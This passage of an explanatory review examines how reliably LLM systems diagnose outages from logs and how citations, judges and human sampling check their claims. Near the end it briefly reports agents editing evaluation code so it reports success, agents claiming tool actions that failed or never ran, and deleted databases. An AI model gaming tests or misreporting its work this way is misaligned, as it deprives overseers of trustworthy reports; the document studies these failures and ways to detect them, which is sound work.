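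### How ASTRA gets from a log to a report

Three agents gather evidence. One looks for similar faults among about 130,000 past tickets, one analyses the logs, and one searches the technical documentation.

The log agent starts with ordinary code, because a single log can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. The code keeps every line that passes at least one of five tests:

- The severity label marks an error or a warning.
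- The message contains a word such as "fault", "crash" or "timeout".
- The line records a change of state, such as a restart.
- The line shows a component in trouble, for example an overflowing queue.
- The line contains keywords from the ticket or from similar past tickets.

In the shop's log, L2, L3 and L4 would pass because of their severity labels, and L5 would pass because it records a restart. L1 records a successful deployment, so it would probably pass only if the ticket or a similar one mentioned checkout or a deployment.

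The code then adds the five lines before and the five lines after each line it kept, groups minor lines that look alike, and passes at most 2,000 lines to a language model. The excerpt reached that limit for 84% of tickets, so the model may often not have received lines that the code had found. Five lines can also be very little context. The shop's deployment came almost four minutes before the timeout, and a busy service could write thousands of lines in that time.

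The model has to quote at least one log line for every finding. It is instructed to report what happened rather than why, and to write "Root cause not determinable from logs alone" if the cause is unclear. The model also receives the confirmed causes of similar past tickets. It is allowed to use them only to interpret the log, but a past ticket about a connection leak could make it more likely to find lines that fit one.

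Next, the model extracts five to ten claims from each agent's output. It labels a claim as causal or symptomatic only when the difference is clear, because forcing a choice introduced more noise. A causal label means only that the claim is about a cause, not that anyone has tested the claim.

For each claim, the model copies the passage from the agent's output that best supports it and rates how strong the support is. Code checks that at least 60% of the passage's words appear in that output. If fewer do, ASTRA substitutes a passage selected by keyword. The final report can state claims tagged "verified" as facts, but it has to introduce those tagged "unverified" with words such as "Analysis suggests".

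### What the "verified" tag establishes

The "verified" tag is weaker than its name suggests, because the code compares the passage with the output of ASTRA's own agent, not with the raw log. Suppose the log agent writes that payments timed out after 500 ms, when L3 has 5000. If a later step copies that mistake exactly, the claim can still be tagged "verified". Javaji and colleagues describe no check of the log agent's quotations against the raw log.

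The 60% threshold also lets many errors through. If the agent had copied L3 correctly and the later step changed 5000 to 500, five of the six words in "timeout acquiring connection after 500 ms" would still match. The check is meant to catch invented error codes and parameter names, but a single invented code in an otherwise genuine sentence would pass. The check also ignores word order, so "Payments failed because checkout failed" would score 100% against "checkout failed because payments failed", which contains the same words.

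Even an exact match would show only that an agent wrote the passage. If the log agent ignored its instructions and wrote that version 42 leaked connections, that sentence could serve as evidence for that same claim.

### Clear reports that blame the wrong component

An LLM judge scored each final report from 0 to 5 against the engineers' analysis. The average was 4.94 for clarity and 4.88 for relevance, but only 2.63 for accuracy.

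A report counted as useful if it scored at least 3 for accuracy, which required the right symptom and the right family of components but not the right specific cause. By this standard, 59.9% of the reports were useful. Only 11.7% scored 4 or 5, which required the same cause as the engineers' or something close to it. The remaining useful reports, 48.2% of the total, identified the right area but gave a different cause.

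A reader could not have told the accurate reports from the inaccurate ones by how they were written. The correlation between clarity and accuracy was 0.22, so clarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The longest fifth of the reports were slightly less accurate than the shortest fifth.

The researchers examined the 396 reports that scored 2 or less and found that ASTRA had named a plausible but wrong component in 68.4% of them. Fewer than ten, or under 3%, contained fabricated technical details. These reports were wrong about the cause of the failure much more often than about the contents of the log.

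The 3% figure may miss some fabrications, because the researchers sorted the errors by accuracy score and by reading reports, and they don't describe searching the logs for every quoted identifier. They also give no fabrication rate for the other 591 reports, even though a report can name the right area and still include an invented error code.

Some causes were not in the evidence. ASTRA's accuracy averaged 2.03 on hardware faults, and it found the right area for only 32.2% of them. Diagnosing these faults often requires sensor readings from the circuit boards, which ASTRA doesn't receive. Its average was highest, at 2.90, for faults caused by a missing requirement or specification, because the tickets and documents often describe such gaps directly.

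### Why revising the reports did not help

ASTRA also has an internal judge that reviews each draft, requests more evidence from the agents and sends the report back for revision. For the 674 tickets that went through all five rounds, the average score for technical depth fell from 4.36 to 3.83, with almost all of the drop coming in the first revision. The average accuracy score fell from 2.72 to 2.63, with accuracy falling for 24.8% of these tickets and rising for 16.2%.

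The internal judge doesn't have access to the right answer. It checks whether a draft names a specific cause, includes traceable details and covers everything from symptom to fix. When it required broader coverage, the model tended to replace error codes and parameter values, which a reader could have looked up in the log, with general explanations.

The scoring rules also penalize admitting uncertainty about the cause. On the root cause criterion, a draft that names no cause gets 1 out of 5, one that names only a general fault area gets 3, and any score of 3 or less triggers a revision. The log agent can write that the cause isn't clear from the logs, but a final report that repeats this has to be revised.

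### Whether the claim-evidence step reduces fabrication

Javaji and colleagues credit the low rate of fabrication to the step that links claims to evidence. They may be right, but they report no results for ASTRA without that step, and the appendix contains only the prompts. The model might have fabricated just as rarely without the step, since it was already given the log excerpt and an instruction to quote.

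The grades are also uncertain, because one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, both wrote and graded the reports, and no engineers checked its scores. If a model tends to score its own writing too highly, the true accuracy is lower than 2.63.

### Reasoning errors behind genuine quotations

ASTRA's scores show little about how the model arrived at the wrong component. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) examined models' reasoning in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They gave six open-weight models the alerts from a fault in one of two test applications and a map of the dependencies between components. Each model had to propose three causes in order of likelihood, each with a component, a type of fault, a justification and the path by which the fault spread.

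The researchers ran 48,000 such diagnoses, which took 228 days of computing time. They compiled a list of 16 reasoning failures from a sample of the results, then used GPT-5 to search for them in 3,073 records of the models' reasoning. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of GPT-5's annotations and reported an agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

One failure is fabricated evidence, which the judge records when a model cites a specific alert, metric or log entry that the judge can't find in the input after up to three quick searches. The invented pool reading from 09:57:30 would count.

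Another error is spurious causal attribution, where a model's output links one event to another as its cause without support from the alerts, or through a connection that isn't on the map. For example, a report might attribute the shop's timeout to a search service that never communicates with payments, even though every line it quotes from that service is genuine. A program could catch this error if it had an accurate map of the system. The judge accepts speculation that is plausible and fits both the alerts and the map.

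A third failure is evidential insufficiency, where the evidence is real but too weak or too general for the claim. The judge applies a checklist of six items, which its prompt lists without explaining. They could be read as the following questions, applied here to the claim that version 42 leaked connections:

| Item | Question | Answer for version 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal precedence | Did the suspected cause come first? | Yes, by 3 minutes and 42 seconds |
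| Frequency | Does the evidence recur? | No, the log has one timeout |
| Mechanism | Could this cause have produced the effect? | Unclear, since the pool belongs to payments |
| Discriminability | Does the evidence fit this cause better than its rivals? | No, a sale fits equally well |
| Provenance clarity | Did the trouble start in the component that reported it? | Unclear, since payments may have been waiting for a slow database |
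| Granularity | Is the evidence as specific as the claim? | No, L1 names a release and not a bug |

The claim clearly passes only on timing. An engineer could ask the same six questions before accepting any cause, and would need to know the system to answer most of them.

### What went with wrong answers

Four failures by the model most clearly predicted a wrong answer: fixating on one hypothesis, repeating itself without making progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after later evidence had contradicted it. When any one of these occurred, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45% lower in relative terms.

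A report could have all four problems even if every quotation in it is genuine. Requiring quotations might even make arbitrary evidence harder to notice, because the reader sees a real log line but not the more informative ones that the model left out.

These are associations, and some may be inflated. Difficult faults could cause both stalled reasoning and wrong answers. The judge's prompt also included the true root cause, along with an instruction not to mark a failure just because the model had disagreed with it. Even so, including the right answer may make a judge more likely to find fault with the reasoning behind a wrong one.

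The absence of fabricated evidence from the top four doesn't show that it does little harm. The researchers flagged a run if any of its three hypotheses contained a failure, and counted the run as correct if any of the three was right. A model could therefore support its third guess with an invented alert, and the run would still count as correct if its first guess was right. Under this method, runs with evidential insufficiency were correct more often than runs without it, which Riddell and colleagues consider an artefact of asking for three hypotheses when the model might have had confidence in only one or two.

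Another of their results bears more directly on whether grounding an explanation improves the diagnosis. On the easier application, Meta's Llama 3.3 either answered in one go or first made a plan and explored the map with tools. With the plan and tools, the share of its first answers whose path followed real connections rose from 45% to 72%, but the share with the right component and type of fault did not improve, going from 25% to 23%.

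The researchers also removed one kind of alert at a time. Removing logs mainly made the models worse at naming the type of fault, by up to 13 percentage points, while removing metrics made them worse at locating it. A report written from logs alone may therefore be more reliable about the type of fault than about its location.

### Complete evidence with a wrong answer, and the reverse

Newer benchmarks grade the evidence separately from the answer. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) records whether an agent collected all the evidence needed for a diagnosis and whether its diagnosis was right. The share of cases with complete evidence but a wrong diagnosis was as low as 1.5% in some results, and 18 to 22% for Qwen3-14B, a small model.

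Agents also reach conclusions too early. In 73% of the cases the researchers audited, the agent stopped as soon as it saw a revealing error message and never traced it back to the setting or resource behind it. In the shop, an agent making this mistake would read "502 from payments" in L4 and close the investigation. Its quotation would be accurate, and it might even name the right service, but it wouldn't have found what caused the error.

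*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data systems, calls a correct answer without proper grounds a "lucky guess". It cites a similar finding from the OpenRCA 2.0 benchmark, where many correct identifications were ungrounded. A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives these guesses full credit, so its scores can overstate how well a model diagnoses failures.

One response is to score the evidence as well as the diagnosis. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) describes a competition with 400 faults in which agents earn points for naming the right component and for covering the key evidence from each kind of data, so a lucky guess earns fewer points. But someone has to decide in advance which evidence is key, and an agent may find another valid route to the cause, as happened in 5% of the cases in the *Cloud-OpsBench*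 audit.

The same gap appears in agent transcripts. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) tests whether a system can find the step where a long agent run first went wrong. With better selection, the candidate evidence included the true step more often, but the number of correct answers rose by less. Adding validation raised the share of usable outputs from 89% to 97%, but changed whether the answer was correct in only three of 200 transcripts.

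### How accurate current models are

The models that Riddell and colleagues tested are now old. The best, Qwen3-32B, gave a fully correct first answer for 31% of faults in the easier application and 3.5% in the harder one, which comes from the OpenRCA benchmark. Newer models do much better if they can explore the data. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in Codex without any special preparation for diagnosing outages. It correctly answered 44.9% of OpenRCA's questions and 57.4% of those in another benchmark, RCAEval.

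The researchers then built OpsHarness, which adds knowledge about the system under investigation and updates it after each diagnosis. It raised average accuracy across four models from 36.1% to 59.0%. The added knowledge includes which measurements are always noisy, much like the fault-free profiles that Lee and colleagues built for OpenRCA's bank.

Scores vary widely between benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* uses saved records of incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. An agent inspects the records and names everything that contributed to the failure, and it loses points for naming things that did not contribute. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 47%, for Claude Opus 4.7. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%.

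Edge Delta's *RCA Bench* gives a very different picture. Edge Delta sells monitoring software and wrote the benchmark itself. Every model gets the same data and the same command line, and both GPT-6 Astra and a version of Gemini 4 have a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in three sets of results, which makes the contrast plain:

| Benchmark | What the model worked with | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
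| OpenRCA, as tested by Lee and colleagues | One fixed prompt | 10.6% |
| ITBench-AA | Incident records it could explore | 56.2% |
| RCA Bench | Data and a command line | 0.967 out of 1 |

The three benchmarks contain different failures and score them differently, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of exploring the data. It does show that no single one of these numbers measures the accuracy of AI root cause analysis in general. Even one benchmark can include systems on which different methods perform best. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn engineers in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* not to read the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system.

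Edge Delta's results are most useful for comparing old and new models on the same test. ASTRA's model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.465 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.356. A system like ASTRA would probably diagnose more faults correctly with a current model, but it still couldn't quote the hardware data, because nobody collected it.

Newer models also still make mistakes that a quotation can't reveal. In one of Huang and colleagues' test cases, an agent investigated slow responses in a telecom system at about 02:15. It found the right period but blamed a machine whose count of network errors had jumped more than any other measurement. That counter was always noisy under load. The actual cause was an overloaded processor in a container, where the rise was smaller in absolute terms but started from almost nothing. The agent's numbers were real, so a report could have cited them accurately and still named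 the wrong cause.

Experienced people do this too. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud company who saw active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and concluded that the database was closing connections. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that repairing the database hadn't helped. A container elsewhere had gone from 1.6% to 98% processor use, and restarting it ended the incident. The engineer noted that session counts can fluctuate under load, and six days later quickly found the cause of a similar incident.

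### The closest thing to a direct comparison

None of these studies tests the same model on the same logs with and without a quotation rule. *INQUEST* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes an agent of the same name that reads a bug report, including any logs pasted into it, and looks for the faulty code. The researchers tested the agent on reports from 27 open-source projects and counted an answer as right if developers had fixed the bug by changing the code the agent identified.

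Like EviRCA, INQUEST follows a procedure fixed in code. Software first groups the report's log lines into numbered events and collects files that might be at fault. The model then judges one file at a time, naming the suspicious functions and the line of code it based its verdict on. Finally, the model ranks the files and writes a chain of steps from symptom to cause. Every step must name a log event or state that there is none.

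The researchers compared this with a free agent that had the same model, tools and initial evidence but decided for itself what to do and when to stop. On 26,537 reports, the results were:

| | Free agent | INQUEST |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the explanation that cite a log event | 0% | 57.3% |
| Right file ranked first | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| Right function ranked first | 39.8% | 53.8% |

The share of steps with citations rose from zero to more than half, while the choice of file hardly changed. The 14-point gain for functions is substantial, but the log citations can hardly have caused it, because the model names the functions before it writes the explanation. Sehgal and colleagues attribute the gain to the model reading each file separately with its code in view. Having to point to a line of code may also have helped, but they didn't test that on its own.

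A program checked the citations and found that 85.7% named a real event or quoted the report word for word. The others paraphrased a line. About half of all steps therefore have a confirmed link to the log. Nobody judged whether the reasoning between the steps was sound, and the researchers note that a chain of reasoning can include a real line and still lead to the wrong cause.

In one of their examples, Apache Kafka had wrongly marked a disk as offline. The report included a stack trace (a list of the functions running when the error occurred), which pointed to code that had tried to use a closed file. That code was fine. The fault was in a different source file, which had allowed Kafka to delete data while still writing it to disk. Anyone who quoted the stack trace would have been right about where the error appeared but would have started looking for the cause in the wrong place.

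In 49% of the reports, the text named none of the files that developers later changed. INQUEST ranked a correct file first for 52.8% of these reports, compared with 83.3% of the others. It also did worse on reports with a stack trace (66.5%) than on reports with neither a stack trace nor a recognisable log line (70.8%). The researchers did not test the same reports with the logs removed, so how much the logs contributed is unknown.

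Gopal and Krishnan derived rules from past failures in OpenRCA's marketplace and discarded any that didn't cite a specific reading, log entry or trace. On a separate part of the marketplace, their system solved 35.90% of cases with these rules, 24.36% with rules that the researchers had developed with an AI assistant, and 19.23% with rules that a model had written from just the names of the faults and metrics. That model never saw the data, which may be why its rules scored lower, rather than their lack of citations.

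They produced the material for those rules by giving a model the correct cause of each failure and asking it to work backwards to the evidence. This helped them find cases where the original diagnosis had missed something. But they warn that a model given the answer can build a chain of evidence that wouldn't have been enough to identify that answer on its own.

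## How a finished analysis is checked against the raw logs

A reader can't tell from a finished report whether the model found its evidence first or worked backwards from a conclusion, but can still compare each claim with the raw log. The cheapest comparisons take a program a fraction of a second, and the most expensive take up an engineer's afternoon. It therefore makes sense to run them in order of cost and pass on only the claims that survive. Every check misses something, as the shop's outage illustrates:

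| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Following the pointer | A citation of L9, when the log has six lines | A citation of L4 for the timeout in L3 |
| Exact matching | The invented pool reading from 09:57:30 | L1 quoted as evidence of a leak |
| Word overlap | A quotation made up mostly of new words | The invented pool reading, which resembles L6 |
| Reading the neighbouring lines | L6 quoted as if payments had recovered by itself | A cause logged thousands of lines earlier |
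| Recomputing counts and times | "The pool was nearly full 27 minutes earlier" | A correct count of the wrong thing |
| LLM judge of support | L1 quoted as evidence of a leak | A false claim on the same topic as the quotation |
| Human review | A cause that makes no sense for this system | Anything in lines the reviewer doesn't open |

### Following pointers and matching quotations

A pointer resolves if it leads to a place in the log that exists, but the contents of a log can change. A busy server regularly starts a new file and deletes the oldest one, so line 3 may be a different line tomorrow. If an agent runs its tests, edits the code and runs them again, "the test output" could mean either result. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) therefore ties each claim to a span of source text, the version of that source, and the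 ordered steps the agent had taken before making the claim. A program could use that order to reject a claim that the tests passed if the agent made it before running any tests.

The checker also needs the original log's line numbers. Courts have a similar problem when they check citations, because lawyers now file briefs with citations that a model invented or misdescribed. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. With legal database and web search tools, GPT-5 caught all of the invented cases and 82.6% of the misquotations, but only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often leave out the official page numbers, so the model had nothing to compare the cited ones with. A log report has the same weakness if its line numbers come from an excerpt.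 If the excerpt starts at line 40,000 of the log, the model's L3 is line 40,002.

A program that searches the log for a quotation should ignore differences in spacing and capital letters, because reports often wrap long lines or change their case. Ignoring more is risky. If the program also removes punctuation, the reading "3/50" in L6 becomes "350".

Exact matching can still accept a wrong number. If a report gives the timeout in L3 as 500 instead of 5000 and leaves off the "ms", a simple search will find "timeout acquiring connection after 500" in the line, because 5000 begins with 500. The program should therefore match whole words or require the report to quote the whole line.

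### Why word overlap is a weak check

The tenfold error that ASTRA's 60% threshold lets through is even harder to catch in a longer quotation. Seven of the eight words in "payments ERROR timeout acquiring connection after 500 ms" are in L3, so the overlap is 87.5%, but exact matching rejects the quotation.

A word-overlap check can even accept a line that never existed. The invented reading "09:57:30 payments INFO pool 4/50 connections in use" shares six of its eight words (75%) with L6. The two words that differ are the time and the reading, the information the quotation is meant to provide. Log lines come from templates, so a fabricated line in the right format will usually resemble many real ones.

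A higher threshold doesn't solve this, because a quotation of *n* words with one wrong word has an overlap of (*n* − 1)/*n*. A 90% threshold would reject the eight-word quotation but accept one wrong number in any quotation of ten words or more. A 95% threshold would still accept one wrong number in any quotation of twenty words or more.

Overlap is more useful for paraphrases, which exact matching can't handle, if numbers are checked more strictly. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for AI agents that draw on several sources. A claim fails if it contains a value, such as a number, date, unit or identifier, that is missing from the source, however many other words match. Overlap can help a doubtful claim pass only if all such values are present, and the threshold can then be as low as 55%. Version numbers need care when adapting this checker to logs,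 because it ignores digits inside words and may not distinguish v41 from v42.

### Neighbouring lines, counts and times

A program can display the lines around a quotation, but someone still has to read them. The program should take those lines from the raw log, not from the report, because a model that left the restart out of its explanation may also leave it out of its excerpt.

A query can recompute any count or time difference in the report, but it has to use the same definition. For example, *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that turns a long agent run into a timeline, with links from each label to the transcript. It demonstrates the software on an agent researching and writing a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens by one count and involved 14.5 million tokens of "new work" by another.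 The larger figure also counts some of the text the models read, which probably explains the difference. A reader who recomputed one figure and compared it with the other would wrongly conclude that the reported count was incorrect.

Checking the order of events across servers requires clocks that agree. L4, from checkout, is timestamped one second after L3, from payments. If the two servers' clocks can differ by two seconds, the log doesn't establish which error came first. The order of lines in a file doesn't settle this either. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a position on their timeline doesn't establish how much time passed or the exact order of events across agents.

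### How well LLM judges detect a bad citation

LLM judges are much better at detecting off-topic sources than on-topic sources that don't support the claim.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models can tell if a cited page supports the passage that cites it. Each of 14 model configurations received the passage and the text of the cited page, for about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. In the easy test, Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and the models caught 93 to 100% of the errors. In the hard test, Verma changed only the page number, and the models caught only 37 to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. The hard test is more relevant to log reports, because citing the wrong line from the right service is like citing the wrong page from the right case.

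In one example, a passage quoted a rule about judging statements in context, but the substituted page described competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something close to the rule. It invented a similar justification for about two thirds of the errors it missed. Many of the passages contained a verbatim quotation. When GPT-5 missed an error in one of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. Exact matching would have caught those cases with almost no computation, so it makes sense to run it before asking a judge.

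Verma then changed the instructions. The new prompt told the model to look for any quoted words on the page, and to accept the citation only if this particular page supported the claim. All 14 configurations caught more of the wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points for opinions and 7 to 36 for briefs. They also rejected more of the valid citations. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common errors are. If 50 citations out of 1,000 were wrong, the rates for court opinions would give:

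| Model and prompt | Errors caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 28 | 110 |
| GPT-5, page-specific prompt | 34 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary prompt | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, page-specific prompt | 26 | 48 |

With GPT-5, the new prompt would find six or seven more errors and raise about 50 more false alarms. With Claude Opus 4.6, it would find seven or eight more errors and raise only about ten more false alarms, but the model would still miss nearly half of the wrong pages.

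Newer models may do better, but in this test GPT-5.4 caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5 unless it reasoned at length first. Doing so raised its detection rate on court opinions from 48.5% to 59.8% and slightly reduced its false alarms. Three legal analysts reviewed a sample and agreed with the answer key in 84 to 88% of cases, so some of the altered citations probably still supported their passages, and the scores may be a little too low.

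### When the evidence is real but the source is wrong

Alvarez and colleagues test for a different error, in which a claim is true but the answer attributes it to the wrong source. An answer might cite a patient's chart for a drug's effect on mortality when the evidence is in a research abstract. A checker that pools all the sources would find the evidence and approve the claim. "The checkout log shows 48 of 50 connections in use" has the same fault, because the line with that count, L2, comes from the payments log.

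One checker first picks the source most likely to support a claim, then judges whether it does, and then compares that source with the one named in the answer. In a test on 361 claims from 40 transcripts of medical agents, it blocked 138 of the 139 unsupported claims, but also 67 of the 222 sound ones. MiniCheck, an existing checker that ignores where evidence comes from, was about as good at deciding what to block.

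ProvenanceGuard picked the right source for 85.8% of the claims that had one, with at most two sources to choose from. On a harder set with many similar sources, its accuracy fell to 50.3%. A log from twenty near-identical servers is probably closer to the harder set. In a separate test, the checker also caught all 50 planted misattributions, although each was a single, clear swap.

The system can rewrite a blocked answer and check it again. All 173 blocked answers in the full collection passed after rewriting, but in 144 of them the system had replaced the content it couldn't verify with a cautious statement that made no claim. A log report could also get a perfect score by replacing its findings with such statements, but it would then tell the engineer nothing about the outage.

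### Asking a judge more than once

Asking a judge the same question several times shows how stable its answers are. In the Transect demonstration, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the agent's 580 main steps by kind of research activity, five times per step. All five labels matched for 81.7% of the steps. The steps where the labels differed are good places for a person to start reading.

Identical answers can still be wrong, and Transect displays a warning when average agreement is above 95% or below 80%. By default, a second round of judging reviews the labels with low confidence or low agreement, plus a spot check of about 5% of the labels. The reviewing model receives the original label, so Pilditch and colleagues don't treat its agreement as independent confirmation.

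The software can also test whether a judge relies too much on category names. It replaces each name with a neutral code, keeps the definitions, and runs the judge again. If many labels change, the names may have influenced the judge more than the definitions did. A team analyzing outages could try this with a category called "root cause".

Only a comparison with human labels can show how often the judge is right. Dubois and colleagues recommend drawing the sample from every category the judge uses, from passed and failed runs, and from cases where the judge was unsure. If the judge reports only the cases it finds, people should also read transcripts in which it found nothing. The human raters shouldn't see the judge's answers or know what result the researchers expect. Subjective labels need several raters, and researchers need to repeat the validation whenever they change the model.

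Kirgis and colleagues advise testing a judge on transcripts that played no part in refining its instructions, because a judge adjusted to fit one set will look better on that set than on new material. Their own example doesn't quite meet this standard. One researcher labelled 400 transcripts for signs that an agent had refused its task, and the judge scored 0.998 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The team then refined the definition of one category and tested the judge on the same set again.

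The purpose of the analysis should determine which errors matter most. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for agents that deleted a database. Such deletions are rare, so people can dismiss a few false alarms by hand, and the judge should be set to miss as few cases as possible. An analysis that estimates how often a behaviour leads to failure has to limit both false alarms and missed cases.

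### Claims that something never happened

If a report claims that last night's backup never started, the evidence has to be a search that found nothing. An empty result supports the claim only if the search covered the whole log and a backup would have left a line the search would match. The search could miss a backup that did start if the program writes "snapshot begun" instead of "backup started", or writes to a different file. It could also miss one if the server records only warnings and errors, or if the disk that holds the log was full.

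Comparing the log with those from other nights can rule out most of these possibilities. If the same search finds one line for each of the previous 30 nights and none for last night, the search terms are right and the backup normally leaves a record. Other messages from the same program during the night would show that it could still write to the log. It is then reasonable to infer that the backup never started, although the log shows only that no start was recorded.

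Pilditch and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked the references in the AI agent's manuscript. They searched three registries of academic papers and found no match for 18 of the 46. The same search failed for only 4 of the 69 references in a human-written paper on the same problem, so gaps in the registries probably don't explain most of the 18, though the researchers don't call those references fabricated.

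A judge's labels are weaker evidence than a text search that something is absent from a log. The judge labeled none of the agent's 580 steps "Analysis design", but it had to choose one main activity for each step, so it could have missed planning that the agent did alongside something else.

### Logs that lose lines before the model reads them

The model may never have received the log lines that contradict its analysis. ASTRA's model, for example, gets at most 2,000 lines. If a model received only L3 to L6 of the shop's log, it could write that nothing had changed before the timeout, although L1 records a deployment. A program that checked this claim against the excerpt would confirm it, so the check has to use the raw log.

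The software that prepares the excerpt could record its first and last timestamps, the number of lines it kept and the number it dropped. If the report prints these figures, a reader can see when a claim about the whole morning is based on two minutes of log.

Software can also cut text in the middle of a message. By default, the Transect judge that divides a run into phases receives at most 300 characters of each message. An agent that describes its progress at length and reports only at the end that two tests failed could therefore look successful. Cuts can cause false alarms too. ProvenanceGuard passes at most 1,500 characters of evidence to its judge, so it may block a sound claim whose supporting passage was left out.

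### What an agent wrote and what its tools returned

A transcript might contain the agent's message "I ran the tests and they all pass". Quoting it shows only that the agent wrote it. The evidence for the result is the test program's output, such as "14 passed". If the output is "2 failed", or the transcript contains no output, the quote will still pass an exact-match check. A checker should therefore look up who wrote each quoted line, and accept an agent's message only as evidence of what the agent wrote.

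*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes software that automates this check. It sits between an agent and its tools, keeps a receipt for every call, and compares what the agent later writes with the receipts to catch reports of actions that failed, timed out or never ran. It classified 93.2% of 250 benchmark traces correctly. On 60 live traces, it caught 25 of the 26 with problems (96%) but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones (38%). That false-alarm rate is high, though it may be acceptable when a missed failure would do serious harm.

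Tool output can mislead as well. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever the agent had done. A reader who finds "14 passed" should also check the command that produced it and whether the agent had edited the tests beforehand.

Similar gaps appear when one agent delegates work to another. By default, Transect labels a sub-agent by the instructions it received. If the main agent asks a sub-agent to survey the literature and the sub-agent spends the whole run debugging, the label will still refer to literature. In the demonstration, one sub-agent was told to fix nine problems from a review, and the transcript shows it opening the review. The judge classified this as responding to the review in all five of its answers. Pilditch and colleagues point out that a reader would have to inspect the later edits to learn which problems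 the sub-agent fixed.

*TRACER* (2026) requires agents to cite genuine tool results for every claim, but acknowledges that even this doesn't prove the model used those results to reach the claim.

### How many claims a person should check

Human review costs the most, so people usually have to check a sample. Suppose a reviewer picks 60 claims at random from a large set of reports and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the claims were wrong, the probability of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

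(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The true error rate could thus be anything from zero to about 5%. If it were higher, a clean sample of 60 would turn up less than one time in 20. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of claims checked:

| Claims checked | Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 39% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
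| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The first row shows that a small spot check can establish little. Transect divided the agent's run into 129 phases, so a 5% sample is about six. Even if a person checked six random phases and found every label correct, more than a third of all the labels could still be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the claims are independent, but claims in the same report often share errors. If a server's clock is wrong, every time taken from that server is wrong. Sixty claims from 60 reports are therefore much better evidence than 60 claims from two. To account for this, Alvarez and colleagues resampled whole transcripts instead of single claims. This gave their checker's main score of 0.802 a range of 0.664 to 0.900, which is wide for a test with 361 claims.

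An error rate also gives every claim equal weight. A report with 59 correct timestamps and a wrong root cause has an error rate below 2%. A reviewer should always check the root cause and any claim that a repair depends on, and sample from the rest.

Sampling the claims in a report can't reveal what the report left out. To find omissions, someone has to sample the log itself, as Dubois and colleagues advise for transcripts in which a judge found nothing. Reading a modest sample can still leave many missed cases undetected. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and a person reads 60 of the other 950 without finding a missed case. The upper bound on the rate of missed cases is 4.9%, which allows for about 46 among the 950, almost as many as the judge flagged.

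A human reviewer may not check the analysis against the log. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented references in research papers, surveyed 30 peer reviewers. Of these, 76.7% said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. A reviewed report should therefore list which claims the reviewer compared with the log.

### Whether readers open the citations

Quotations help only if readers check them, and most people rarely open the sources an AI gives them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the US. When Google showed an AI-written summary above the search results, panel members clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits. People may overestimate how often they check. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves,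 2026) reports a UK survey, run by Ipsos for a publishers' association, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different products, and publishers have an interest in the subject.

People may check few references even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

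*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which sources made people more confident in their responses and seemed to make the AI more credible. People who verified the sources got better at deciding when to rely on the AI, but some still relied on it too much. A genuine but irrelevant quotation could therefore do more harm than no quotation, because it reassures readers who don't check it.

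None of these studies involved engineers repairing a broken system, who have stronger reasons to check an answer than someone with a general question, such as why leaves change colour. Huawei's operators named the section with log patterns as a key reason for adopting Log-Insight. They may compare the patterns with the log, or they may only like having them there.

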